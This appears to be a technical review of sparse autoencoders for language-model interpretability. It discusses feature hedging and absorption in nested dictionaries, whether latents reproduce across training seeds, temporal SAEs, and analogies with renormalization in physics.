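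Hedging is nearly the reverse of absorption. It comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity requirement, needs only a correlation between features, and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, so a researcher who picks a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption will get more hedging.

Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because nobody knows the true features. Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that a new latent now represents, its decoder direction should lose that part. They compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two copies and measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They then subtracted the corresponding amount for 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption mainly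 changes the parent latent's encoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, every dictionary tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, showed some hedging. It was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. L0 made little difference, except that very sparse BatchTopK dictionaries showed somewhat more hedging.

The trend with size is probably real, but the measure may exaggerate it. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50%, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Random directions are also a weak baseline. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the new latents and any changes in the old ones will tend to lie in the same high-variance directions, even without hedging.

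One example does fit the explanation closely. A single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 learned to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link CSS files but also to link other kinds of file. The general latent had therefore included part of the direction for its most common special case.

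### Why the first prefixes suffer most

The first prefix of a nested dictionary is itself a small dictionary. In the main Gemma experiment of Bussmann and colleagues, it had 2,048 latents, well within the range where Chanin and colleagues found strong hedging. It hedges slightly less than a separate dictionary of that size because the longer prefixes use the same latents, and training them reduces the hedging.

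We can calculate by how much. On punctuation other than commas, the punctuation latent's lean is pure error. The comma latent can't correct it, since that would take a negative activation. Every prefix therefore penalizes the lean, but only the prefixes without the comma latent benefit from it. With no sparsity penalty, the best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 0.5 × (share of prefixes that contain the parent but not the child)

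With two prefixes, one of which lacks the comma latent, the lean is 7 degrees instead of 13. With five prefixes, it is about 3 degrees if the comma latent is in the second block and 11 degrees if it is in the last.

Putting the child in the last block protects best against absorption, because four prefixes then rely on the parent to fire on commas. But the loss on those same prefixes also falls when the parent leans towards the comma. The nested loss can't encourage the first effect without the second, so it removes some absorption but adds hedging.

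Chanin and colleagues propose to balance absorption and hedging by giving each prefix's loss a separate weight. Absorption removes the child from what the parent latent detects, and hedging adds it, so at the right weight the two should roughly cancel. They tested this on one parent and three children, with a first prefix of one latent. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and each child accompanied it 15% of the time. When the first prefix had no weight, the parent latent showed absorption. When only the first prefix could shape the parent latent, it hedged. With a weight of 0.25, the trained SAE nearly matched the correct solution, but training had started from that solution, so the test doesn't show that the SAE would have found it.

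A single weight no longer worked perfectly when the three children appeared with the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time. At the best weight, about 0.17, the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest one. Children in a language model surely vary in frequency, so the ideal weight would differ for each parent-child pair.

They then trained nested dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with five prefixes, the smallest of 128 latents, and ten seeds per setting. Each prefix's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight, so a multiplier of 0 gives a flat dictionary and 1 gives the usual nested one. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, did better than either extreme on probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption stayed low. But spurious correlation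 removal was best at higher multipliers, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why it disagreed with targeted probe perturbation, the other erasure test. Since Chanin later doubted both tests, the improvement in probing is the most persuasive result.

The weights therefore affect what a general latent represents, as well as its position in the dictionary. Researchers choose them by benchmark performance, and nothing in Gemma corresponds to 0.75. A punctuation latent will probably be recognisable at any reasonable setting, but its exact direction and how strongly it responds to commas will partly depend on the training objective.

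### Steps at the chosen sizes

The levels also depend on the researcher's choices. Peter and Søgaard trained nested dictionaries on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. For each latent, they found the five most similar latents and averaged their positions in the dictionary. These averages jumped at the prefix boundaries in the nested dictionary but not in a flat one, because latents in the nested dictionary mostly resembled others in their own block.

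Gemma's own concepts are very unlikely to change level at dictionary sizes of exactly 16,384 and 32,768. The low similarity between blocks is weak evidence about parent-child relationships, because refinements and unrelated latents are both nearly perpendicular to a parent.

With fixed prefixes, the latents' mean squared activation showed the same boundaries, with a separate plateau for each block. When Peter and Søgaard instead drew a prefix size uniformly at random for each training step, the plateaus disappeared, most of the activation was concentrated in the first latents, and reconstruction improved. The number of levels is therefore a training setting, since three fixed prefixes give three plateaus and random ones give something closer to a continuous ranking. The only pattern common to both is that important latents tend to come early.

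That tendency already exists in flat dictionaries. Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of three flat dictionaries by mean squared activation. Over the middle of the ranking, the values fell roughly as a power law, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27, and they fell faster at the end. Peter and Søgaard describe this as a hierarchical organisation of importance, but it isn't a hierarchy of meaning. Word frequencies also follow roughly a power law, though common words are not generally parent categories of rarer ones.

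Peter and Søgaard compared a nested dictionary with a flat one whose latents were sorted and then cut short. They wanted one dictionary that users could shorten to any length, which they call progressive coding. If nested training only sorted the latents, the two dictionaries would perform equally well. At every shorter length, though, the nested dictionary reconstructed activations more accurately, preserved more of the model's ability to predict text, and kept the distances between activation vectors closer to the original ones. At full length, the two did about equally well.

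Nested training must therefore change the latents and not just their order. Feature splitting probably explains part of the difference, because sorting can't restore a general latent that has been split into specific ones. When Peter and Søgaard sorted two flat dictionaries and cut both to their first 16,384 latents, the one that started with 32,768 did better than the one that started with 65,536. They suggest that the larger dictionary had split a general latent into several specific ones, and that the cut kept only some of them.

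The nested dictionary did worse than the flat one on automated interpretability, in which another language model predicts each latent's activations from a description. Within the nested dictionary, the mean correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost. The innermost latents are easier to describe, which fits the idea that they are general, but they are also more common and so offer more examples to learn from. These dictionaries were trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used, so the outer latents in particular may be undertrained.

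### Do other seeds give the same latents?

An order among latents can be no more reproducible than the latents themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The training text and its order were identical, and only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner by encoder and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

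By this standard, only 42% of the latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

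These numbers are much lower than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 and the 87% that Peng and colleagues found in text embeddings. Dictionary size is one likely reason, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and both higher figures came from smaller dictionaries. The sparsity method also matters, since dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK dictionaries.

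Dictionaries trained from different seeds overlap less as they get larger and their divisions become finer, which is evidence against a hierarchy of scales in the network. If larger dictionaries split general features along divisions already present in the network, different seeds should produce the same splits. Some of the mismatch may come from too little training, because larger dictionaries have more rare latents to learn, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap.

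Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, again with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

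With the same dictionary size, these shares depended heavily on the design:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

HierarchicalTopK is the closest of these to a nested dictionary. It trains one dictionary to reconstruct each input with several values of k at once, so it nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary itself. Compared with ordinary TopK, it explained slightly less variance and had many more stable latents. A stricter objective can make different runs agree more, but that agreement may come from the objective rather than the network. The L1 dictionaries were the most stable of all, yet Dorrell proved that the L1 penalty rules out strict parents and children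 at the optimum. A dictionary can therefore be very reproducible and still distort a hierarchy in every run.

As the training text increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire, but this still did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than switching off the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and grammatical constructions.

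The stable latents also fired more often, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. This suggests that the early part of a nested dictionary, where the common latents are, would be more reproducible than the late part. But frequency is an imperfect guide to reproducibility, since Paulo and Belrose found some frequent latents that appeared in only one run.

The directions of the unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they spanned a similar space each time, so they are not simply noise. That space had fewer dimensions than the space of the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. Across seeds, the first 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can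 describe a plane about equally well.

A coarse description of such a region could therefore be robust even if its finer divisions are not. This would support one level of description, but not a fixed hierarchy below it. The shared region may instead have no coarse meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues show that this mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all of them.

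Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about stability. In *Position*, they argue that agreement between runs should be a standard test of any SAE. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK dictionaries reached 0.80 on language model activations. This figure is hard to compare with 42%, because an average can hide a large unmatched minority. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest only 0.35, the average would also be 0.80.

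Song and colleagues also explain when full agreement is possible. With enough varied data, the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its latents if every input is a sum of exactly k features, the dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, and no two different k-sparse codes give the same vector. In a small artificial test with 16 features, three active on each input, TopK dictionaries of the right size and k recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, while standard SAEs reached 0.63. In GPT-2, however, the L1 dictionaries were more stable. TopK's advantage may therefore depend on using the right k, and nobody knows the right k for a language model.

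### Stable orders and reusable cores

Even a unique flat dictionary has no order, because swapping two latents doesn't change its reconstructions. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ordered SAEs, which fix the order. They extend nested dictionaries by giving every latent its own place, and they don't sample prefix sizes at random. If the underlying dictionary is unique, the order of its latents becomes unique too. Wang and colleagues report better consistency than with nested dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M.

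A reproducible order is useful for comparing two runs latent by latent, but it is weak evidence about the network, since a training objective can guarantee one. Principal component analysis also returns its directions in a fixed order on the same data, from largest variance to smallest, and we wouldn't conclude that the second direction is a special case of the first.

A different approach is to look for early latents that remain useful when everything around them changes. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, started from a nested dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and repeated the following cycle seven times:

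1. Estimate how much each latent in the smallest prefix affects the model's prediction of the next token, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction loss along its direction.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect. This is the core.
3. Copy the core latents' encoder directions into a new dictionary and freeze them.
4. Start everything else from random values, and train again with the core in every prefix.

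The last two cycles had 197 core latents in common. To test whether a new dictionary would use any frozen directions it was given, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another one with a random core of the same size. That dictionary gradually stopped using its core, while the dictionary with the selected core continued to use it.

This shows that the 197 directions are useful to more than one dictionary, but not that nested training would find them again, because each cycle receives the core from the previous one and only keeps or discards it. A stronger test would be to train several nested dictionaries from different seeds, without passing anything between them, and check whether their first blocks contain the same latents.

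The result also depended on sparsity. In shorter runs at different settings, many latents carried over between cycles only when k was 160 or 320. Few did when k was between 20 and 80, and training could collapse at 640. Many published nested dictionaries use an L0 below 100, where the core was least stable. New dictionaries trained with the 197 latents did better than the ordinary nested design on absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. The core seems to contain directions that matter for Gemma's predictions, so it is a good place to look for a coarse level, but Martin-Linares and Ling selected its latents by usefulness, not by whether they are parents of the others.

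### Random networks and frozen directions

Training an SAE on a network that has learned nothing is another way to separate the network's contribution from the SAE's. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got latents with plausible automatic descriptions. Such a transformer still computes something different for each text, so a latent can respond consistently to a word or phrase that the network has never learned anything about.

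Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control to see whether seed stability would reveal the difference. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. The random copy's latents could still get high description scores, but the share of stable ones fell sharply, and this held over a wide range of matching thresholds. Many stable latents in the trained model must therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned, but this result is not evidence of any order among them.

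The second kind of control keeps the trained network but limits what the dictionary can learn, as in the nearly frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues. Shi and colleagues note that these performed nearly as well as fully trained dictionaries on several evaluations.

These results concern descriptions, stability and the quality of single latents, but none of them measures hierarchy. Even if every latent in one run had a good match in another, the links between latents could still differ. For example, two runs could both contain a punctuation latent and a comma latent, with the punctuation latent firing on commas in only one of them. Checking this would require comparing pairs of latents to see whether a parent and child in one dictionary have counterparts with the same relationship in another.

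The most direct control would be a nested dictionary trained on a random network. It should still have an order, because some words are far more common than others and latents for common words remove more error. Its first block would probably fire much more than its last, as in the dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues, so that pattern can't count as evidence of a hierarchy in Gemma. A stricter test would be informative, such as comparing the share of parent-child pairs that pass both conditions of Cao and colleagues. If that share were nearly as high in the random network as in the trained one, the passing pairs would come mostly from the text and the training objective.

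The first-letter test would probably distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. A single latent can fire on most words that begin with S only if the network represents something those words share. In a network with random weights, "short" and "sand" would have little in common beyond chance. The low absorption rate of nested dictionaries on Gemma therefore depends on a property that Gemma learned. The training objective determines whether the dictionary keeps the general latent, but it can't create a shared direction for the letter S if the network doesn't have one.

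### What a recovered tree proves

The best argument for nested training is that it recovers the right features when they are known in advance. Bussmann and colleagues used it to recover an artificial feature tree almost perfectly, and nested dictionaries also matched the true features best in SynthSAEBench. Flat dictionaries failed on the same data, so nested training does not just impose an arbitrary order on any data.

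These experiments measure sensitivity, or how often the method detects a hierarchy that is present. To infer a hierarchy from a nested dictionary, we also need specificity, meaning that the method finds no hierarchy when there is none. Nested training partly meets this requirement when features are independent. It still imposes an order by putting the feature that removes the most error first, but the first latent fires on the second feature's inputs no more often than chance, so a check of activation coverage would correctly find no parent.

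Correlated features are a bigger problem because hedging can make them look like parent and child. In one of the toy settings of Chanin and colleagues, the first feature is present on 25% of inputs. The second is present on 20% of those inputs and 10% of the rest, so 60% of its occurrences are without the first. Neither is a special case of the other. Suppose we train a nested dictionary whose first prefix has one latent and whose full dictionary has two, again with no bias or penalty. The best direction for the first latent leans about 9 degrees towards the second feature, so this latent fires weakly, at about 0.15, even when the second feature appears alone. Its activation coverage of the second latent is therefore 100%, although the first feature is present in only 40% of the second feature's occurrences.

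A threshold or a strong enough sparsity penalty would remove these faint activations. The pair would probably also fail the reconstruction condition of Cao and colleagues, since the first latent contributes little to the second feature's direction. But a researcher who relied on coverage alone would find a perfect parent in data that has none. We can't use artificial trees to measure how often this happens, because their correlated features really are parents and children. A better test of whether nested training finds hierarchies or creates them would use data with similar correlations and frequencies but no tree.

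## Is a coarse dictionary a level of description in its own right?

Even if the training objective determines which latents come first in a nested dictionary, the first prefix could be a useful level of description. It would pass the sufficiency test if, with the later latents off, it could predict or control what the model does. Physicists have a stricter standard for coarse descriptions, and several researchers want to apply it to neural networks.

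### What a scale is in physics

A coarse description in physics starts with a rule, called a coarse-graining map, that turns any fine description into a coarse one. The coarse description should obey laws that involve only coarse quantities. Physicists also want to show that the discarded details have little effect at the coarse level.

In a row of tiny magnets, called spins, each spin points up or down. Suppose each spin agrees with its left-hand neighbour 90% of the time, whatever the earlier spins did. If we drop every second spin, two neighbours in the shorter row agree when the dropped spin between them matched both or neither, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The shorter row therefore follows the same kind of rule, with 82% in place of 90%. If we drop every second spin again, the figure falls to about 70%, which is also how often spins four places apart agreed in the original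 row.

The dropped spins have only a local influence. The second spin helps us predict the third, but once we know the third, the second doesn't help us predict the fifth or any later spin.

Renormalization is the method of coarse-graining a system in steps and working out how its laws change at each one. In the row of spins, the probability that neighbours agree falls from 0.9 to 0.82, 0.70 and 0.58, and approaches 0.5, where neighbours are unrelated. A row that starts at 0.8 approaches the same value, so the difference between the two rows stops mattering at long distances. Physicists call a property irrelevant if its influence shrinks with each step and relevant if its influence grows.

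Dropping spins from a two-dimensional grid works less well. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that it produces a law linking distant spins directly. Removing those links by hand makes the law simple again, but its predictions are no longer exact.

### Three ways to make a dictionary coarser

Separately trained dictionaries come with no coarse-graining rule. Each has its own encoder, so the latents that fire in the large dictionary don't directly determine which ones fire in the small one, and researchers have to match latents afterwards. Matching in two steps may also give a different result from matching in one, whereas dropping every second spin twice gives the same row as keeping every fourth spin. When O'Neill and colleagues matched astronomy latents across three dictionary sizes, going through the middle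 size often gave different descendants from matching the smallest and largest directly.

A nested dictionary does have a rule, which is to drop the later latents, and dropping them in one step or several gives the same result. However, the rule has no equivalent of changing 0.9 to 0.82. When physicists drop a spin, they adjust the law to include its average effect, but dropping the comma latent only sets its contribution to zero.

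In the punctuation example, a and b are the punctuation and comma directions, and a fifth of punctuation marks are commas. If we know only that a token is a punctuation mark, the best guess for its activation vector is the average, a + 0.2b. A nested dictionary can approximate this by tilting the punctuation latent towards commas, as in feature hedging. Hedging therefore distorts the feature but improves the coarse description. The full dictionary has to use the same tilted latent, even though it has a comma latent and doesn't need the correction. In physics, by contrast, each scale can have its own version of the law.

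The third option is to combine fine latents into groups, much as physicists replace a block of spins with its average. We could count "punctuation" as active whenever any latent in a punctuation group fires. Grouping can also repair absorption. If the punctuation latent doesn't fire on commas, a group that also contains the comma latent still fires on every punctuation mark, and the group's average contribution is again a + 0.2b.

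But someone has to choose which latents to group. Neighbouring spins form a natural block because most physical interactions act over short distances, but latents have no agreed measure of distance. The Einstein latent could belong with the latents for scientists, famous people or Germany. Meta-SAEs produce candidate groups of this kind, but they overlap.

| Property | Separate dictionaries | Nested prefixes | Grouped latents |
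|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from fine to coarse | No | Yes | Yes, once someone chooses the groups |
| Two steps give the same result as one | Often not | Yes | Yes, if small groups sit inside larger ones |
| Allows for the average effect of missing detail | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the group uses its average contribution |
| Guarantees laws that use only coarse latents | No | No | No |
| Limits the effect of discarded detail | No | No | No |

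Nested prefixes also restrict what the levels can be. *SAE++* (2026), a study of visual concepts, analyses a simplified case in which each prefix reconstructs an input by projecting it onto the span of the prefix's decoder directions. It then measures how far that span is from the space the level is meant to represent.

The animal vectors in Park and colleagues' theory show how nested prefixes can fail to match the intended levels. Suppose the first level should contain only "animal", (1, 0, 0), and the second only "mammal", (1, 1, 0), and "bird", (1, 0, 1). No weighted sum of "mammal" and "bird" gives "animal", so a two-latent prefix that has to keep "animal" can't span the second level. Nested prefixes work better when each level keeps the earlier concepts and adds refinements than when it replaces them.

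### What researchers on renormalization say about SAEs

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish implicit renormalization, which is coarse-graining that a network carries out during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalization, which is coarse-graining that researchers carry out afterwards to interpret the network. Lauren Greenspan's earlier research agenda, *renormalization roadmap* (2025), developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, suggests that SAEs may be "an early attempt at explicit renormalization".

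In their 2026 paper, Greenspan and colleagues compare feature splitting to an increase in resolution. A latent for scientists splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as physical quantities that look identical at a coarse scale become distinct at a finer one. They group dictionary size with settings such as the learning rate and the amount of training data, rather than treating it as the scale itself. They expect that researchers will have to discover the network's own scale, which may combine several measurable quantities. They also say that the finest level of a good description should match the finest structure the network has learned, which implies that a dictionary can be too large as well as too small.

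Nested dictionaries and matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, both seem to find coarse features before fine ones. Greenspan and colleagues take this as evidence that the order is intrinsic to the network's representations. This argument is less convincing than their others, because both methods favour latents that remove a lot of squared error and could agree for that reason alone.

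The agenda's main goal is *separation of scales*, in which fine details can vary without noticeably changing coarse behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees that, given the coarse description, no change to the discarded details can move a chosen measurement by more than a fixed amount. They say current tools can't provide such guarantees.

Average performance is a poor substitute because it can hide the effect of a latent that rarely fires. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, and dropping it raises the model's prediction loss by 5 on that token. The average loss rises by only 0.000005, even though the model's answer on that token may be completely different. Greenspan and colleagues warn about a related problem with what physicists call dangerously irrelevant quantities, which shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

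*renormalization roadmap* also cautions that neural networks, unlike many physical systems, have no known hierarchy of scales separated by many orders of magnitude, so a natural place to stop may be harder to find.

### Running the model on one prefix

The most direct test of a prefix is to replace the model's activations with the prefix's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. The flat dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues trained for comparison did better on this test than the first prefix, so the first prefix is not the best coarse description of its size.

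Peter and Søgaard had better results with less drastic cuts, although they measured reconstruction. The first 16,000 latents of their 65,000-latent nested dictionary reconstructed better than a flat dictionary trained with 16,000 latents. But so did the first 16,000 latents of a flat 65,000-latent dictionary sorted by importance, so the advantage doesn't depend on nested training. A sorted 32,000-latent dictionary cut to the same length did better still. The early part of a dictionary therefore seems to work well by itself if it isn't too small a share of the whole.

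If a dictionary size were a natural level, performance should also improve quickly up to that number of latents and then hardly at all. The rough power law that Peter and Søgaard found for mean squared activation in flat dictionaries has no such cutoff. If it held for all 65,536 latents, those after the first 2,048 would account for between 7% and 26% of the total. There could still be a cutoff in how much the latents affect the model's predictions, which matters more.

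There is less evidence about control. Nested dictionaries did well at erasing concepts, but Bussmann and colleagues used all the latents in those tests. To test the coarse level alone, researchers would need to edit a general latent with the later ones switched off and check whether the edit has the same effect as in the full dictionary. The 197 core latents that Martin-Linares and Ling found would be a good place to start, because the evidence that these latents matter for Gemma's predictions comes from gradients, not from running the model on the core alone.

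### Predicting brain responses

General latents seem to be sufficient for one task outside the language model, predicting how the brain responds to sentences. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used brain scans of eight people who had each listened to 200 sentences three times. They ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of each sentence. They used these averages to predict the response of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue. The predictions also took account of surprisal, which is higher when the language model gives a sentence's words a lower probability.

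The nested dictionary came from Chanin and colleagues and had about 32,000 latents, with a first prefix of 128. For each voxel, one regression selected a small set of useful latents, and another used them to predict responses to held-out sentences. In the first group of voxels studied, the regressions selected 18 latents on average and predicted almost as well as regressions on the original activation vectors.

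For the brain's language network, the regressions used 828 different latents at least once, but they strongly favoured the first 128, which make up only 0.4% of the dictionary. When the researchers restricted the regressions to one block of latents at a time, the first block also predicted best.

Part of this may come from the brain data. Lepori and colleagues note that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its response is a coarse measure. The small number of sentences also favours common latents. If the 200 sentences had ten tokens each, we would expect a latent as rare as those in the last block of Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary (0.02% of tokens) to fire 0.4 times in total, too rarely to be useful in a regression. Lepori and colleagues report that a lack of active latents in the later blocks doesn't explain their result, but a block can have many active latents even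 if each one fires on too few sentences to be useful.

The first 128 latents also don't all have general meanings. One responds to possessive pronouns, such as "his" and "our". Two others fire on the first token, so their averages mostly reflect the sentence's length in tokens. A latent for questions comes later, at position 389. A good control would be the 128 latents with the highest mean squared activation in a flat dictionary. If those predicted brain responses equally well, the result would support using common, strongly active latents, but it wouldn't show that nesting creates a special level.

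The study also tests only prediction. Latents could predict brain responses well without being sufficient for Gemma's own computation.

### Latents that change slowly

Some researchers define a level by how slowly its latents change across a text. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns turns on and off. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, based the design of a dictionary on this difference.

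It has about 16,000 latents, and the first 20% are the high-level ones. Training uses a nested loss with two prefixes, the high-level latents and the full dictionary, plus a contrastive loss that applies only to the high-level latents. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations at the current token of text i and at the previous token of text j. For a batch of N texts, the contrastive loss for text i is

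−ln [exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢN))]

and training also makes the same comparison in the other direction, from previous tokens to current ones. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within each text and 0.1 between them gives a loss of 0.37. If the high-level activations were the same everywhere, every similarity would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The latents therefore have to stay similar within a text but differ between texts.

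Bhalla and colleagues tested this on exam questions. In plots for the small language model Pythia-160M, the temporal dictionary's high-level latents grouped tokens by question and subject, while its low-level ones grouped them more by part of speech. An ordinary nested dictionary mainly grouped tokens by part of speech. In probes on Gemma 2 2B, the temporal dictionary was much better than the ordinary nested and flat ones at identifying the subject and the question, with little or no loss on parts of speech.

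The training partly explains the smooth activations, since neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and the loss rewards latents that represent what the tokens share. Smooth activations are therefore not independent evidence of a level in the network. But the training could only succeed because the model's activations contain topic information that an encoder can extract.

A feature can be general without being slow. "Punctuation mark" is general but changes from token to token, while "text about photosynthesis" is specific but can last for pages. Nested training would tend to put the punctuation latent first, and temporal training would favour the photosynthesis latent. The same network can therefore have two coarse levels, depending on how researchers define a level. In physics, different coarse-graining rules often lead to the same large-scale theory, which makes it easier to believe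 that the theory describes the system and not the rule. Greenspan and colleagues do expect language models to have several natural scales, and they mention slowly changing context, such as topic and emotional tone, as one way models organize information.

Temporal training is closer to physics in one respect, because the distance between two tokens doesn't depend on the dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues describe a method called real-space mutual information, which searches for the summary of a small region that gives the most information about distant regions, excluding a buffer zone in between. Ordinary SAE training instead trains latents to reconstruct the vector they were computed from. The contrastive loss is closer to the physics method, especially in a variant that compares each token with a randomly chosen earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour.

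### From one layer to the next

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines more precisely what it means for a coarse process to have its own laws. It uses software as the model because we can follow what a program does without tracking the hardware. A process is informationally closed if knowing the fine details doesn't improve predictions of it beyond what the process itself provides. It is causally closed if events within the process account for the effects of any intervention that drives it.

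For a language model, the natural test is whether the coarse latents at one layer predict the coarse latents at the next layer without the fine ones. A general feature can easily fail this test. Suppose a later layer has a coarse latent for "a new sentence comes next", which should fire after full stops but not after commas. If a fifth of punctuation marks are commas and the rest are full stops, the best prediction from a punctuation latent alone is 0.8, with an average squared error of 0.16 on punctuation marks. Adding the comma latent reduces the error to zero.

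The punctuation latent is therefore not enough for this purpose, however well it represents punctuation, but a latent for sentence-ending marks would be. Nested training doesn't account for this difference, because it rewards latents only for reconstructing activations at their own layer.

Researchers could measure closure by training nested dictionaries on two layers and predicting the later layer's first prefix in two ways. One predictor would receive only the first prefix from the earlier layer, and the other would receive all of that layer's latents. Both would also need the corresponding latents from preceding tokens, because language models move information between tokens. The difference between their errors would show how much predictive accuracy is lost by leaving out the fine latents.

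In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, so many coarse latents will persist from one layer to the next without any computation. A fair test would therefore measure how well the predictors explain the changes between layers. Hedging could also make the coarse level look more self-contained than it is, because the general latents would carry some of the fine information. An equally large set of the most active latents from a flat dictionary would again be a useful control.

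Testing whether the coarse level is causally closed requires an intervention. Researchers could take two inputs with nearly the same coarse activations, swap their fine latents, and check whether the coarse latents at later layers change. If the coarse level were causally closed, those later latents would barely change.

Existing results on nested dictionaries don't answer this question. Bussmann and colleagues ran their main Gemma experiments on a single layer, and Lepori and colleagues analysed two layers separately. Greenspan and colleagues present this kind of independence between scales as a goal for future tools.

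It is also unclear whether later layers should be coarser or finer. In the comments on *renormalization roadmap*, one reader argued that a network generalizes by throwing away details that don't affect its output, which would make later layers coarser. A reply agreed that this description is valid but added that layers can also refine features and pick up finer distinctions. A coarse level might therefore be closed across some layers and not others, so researchers would have to test several pairs of layers.
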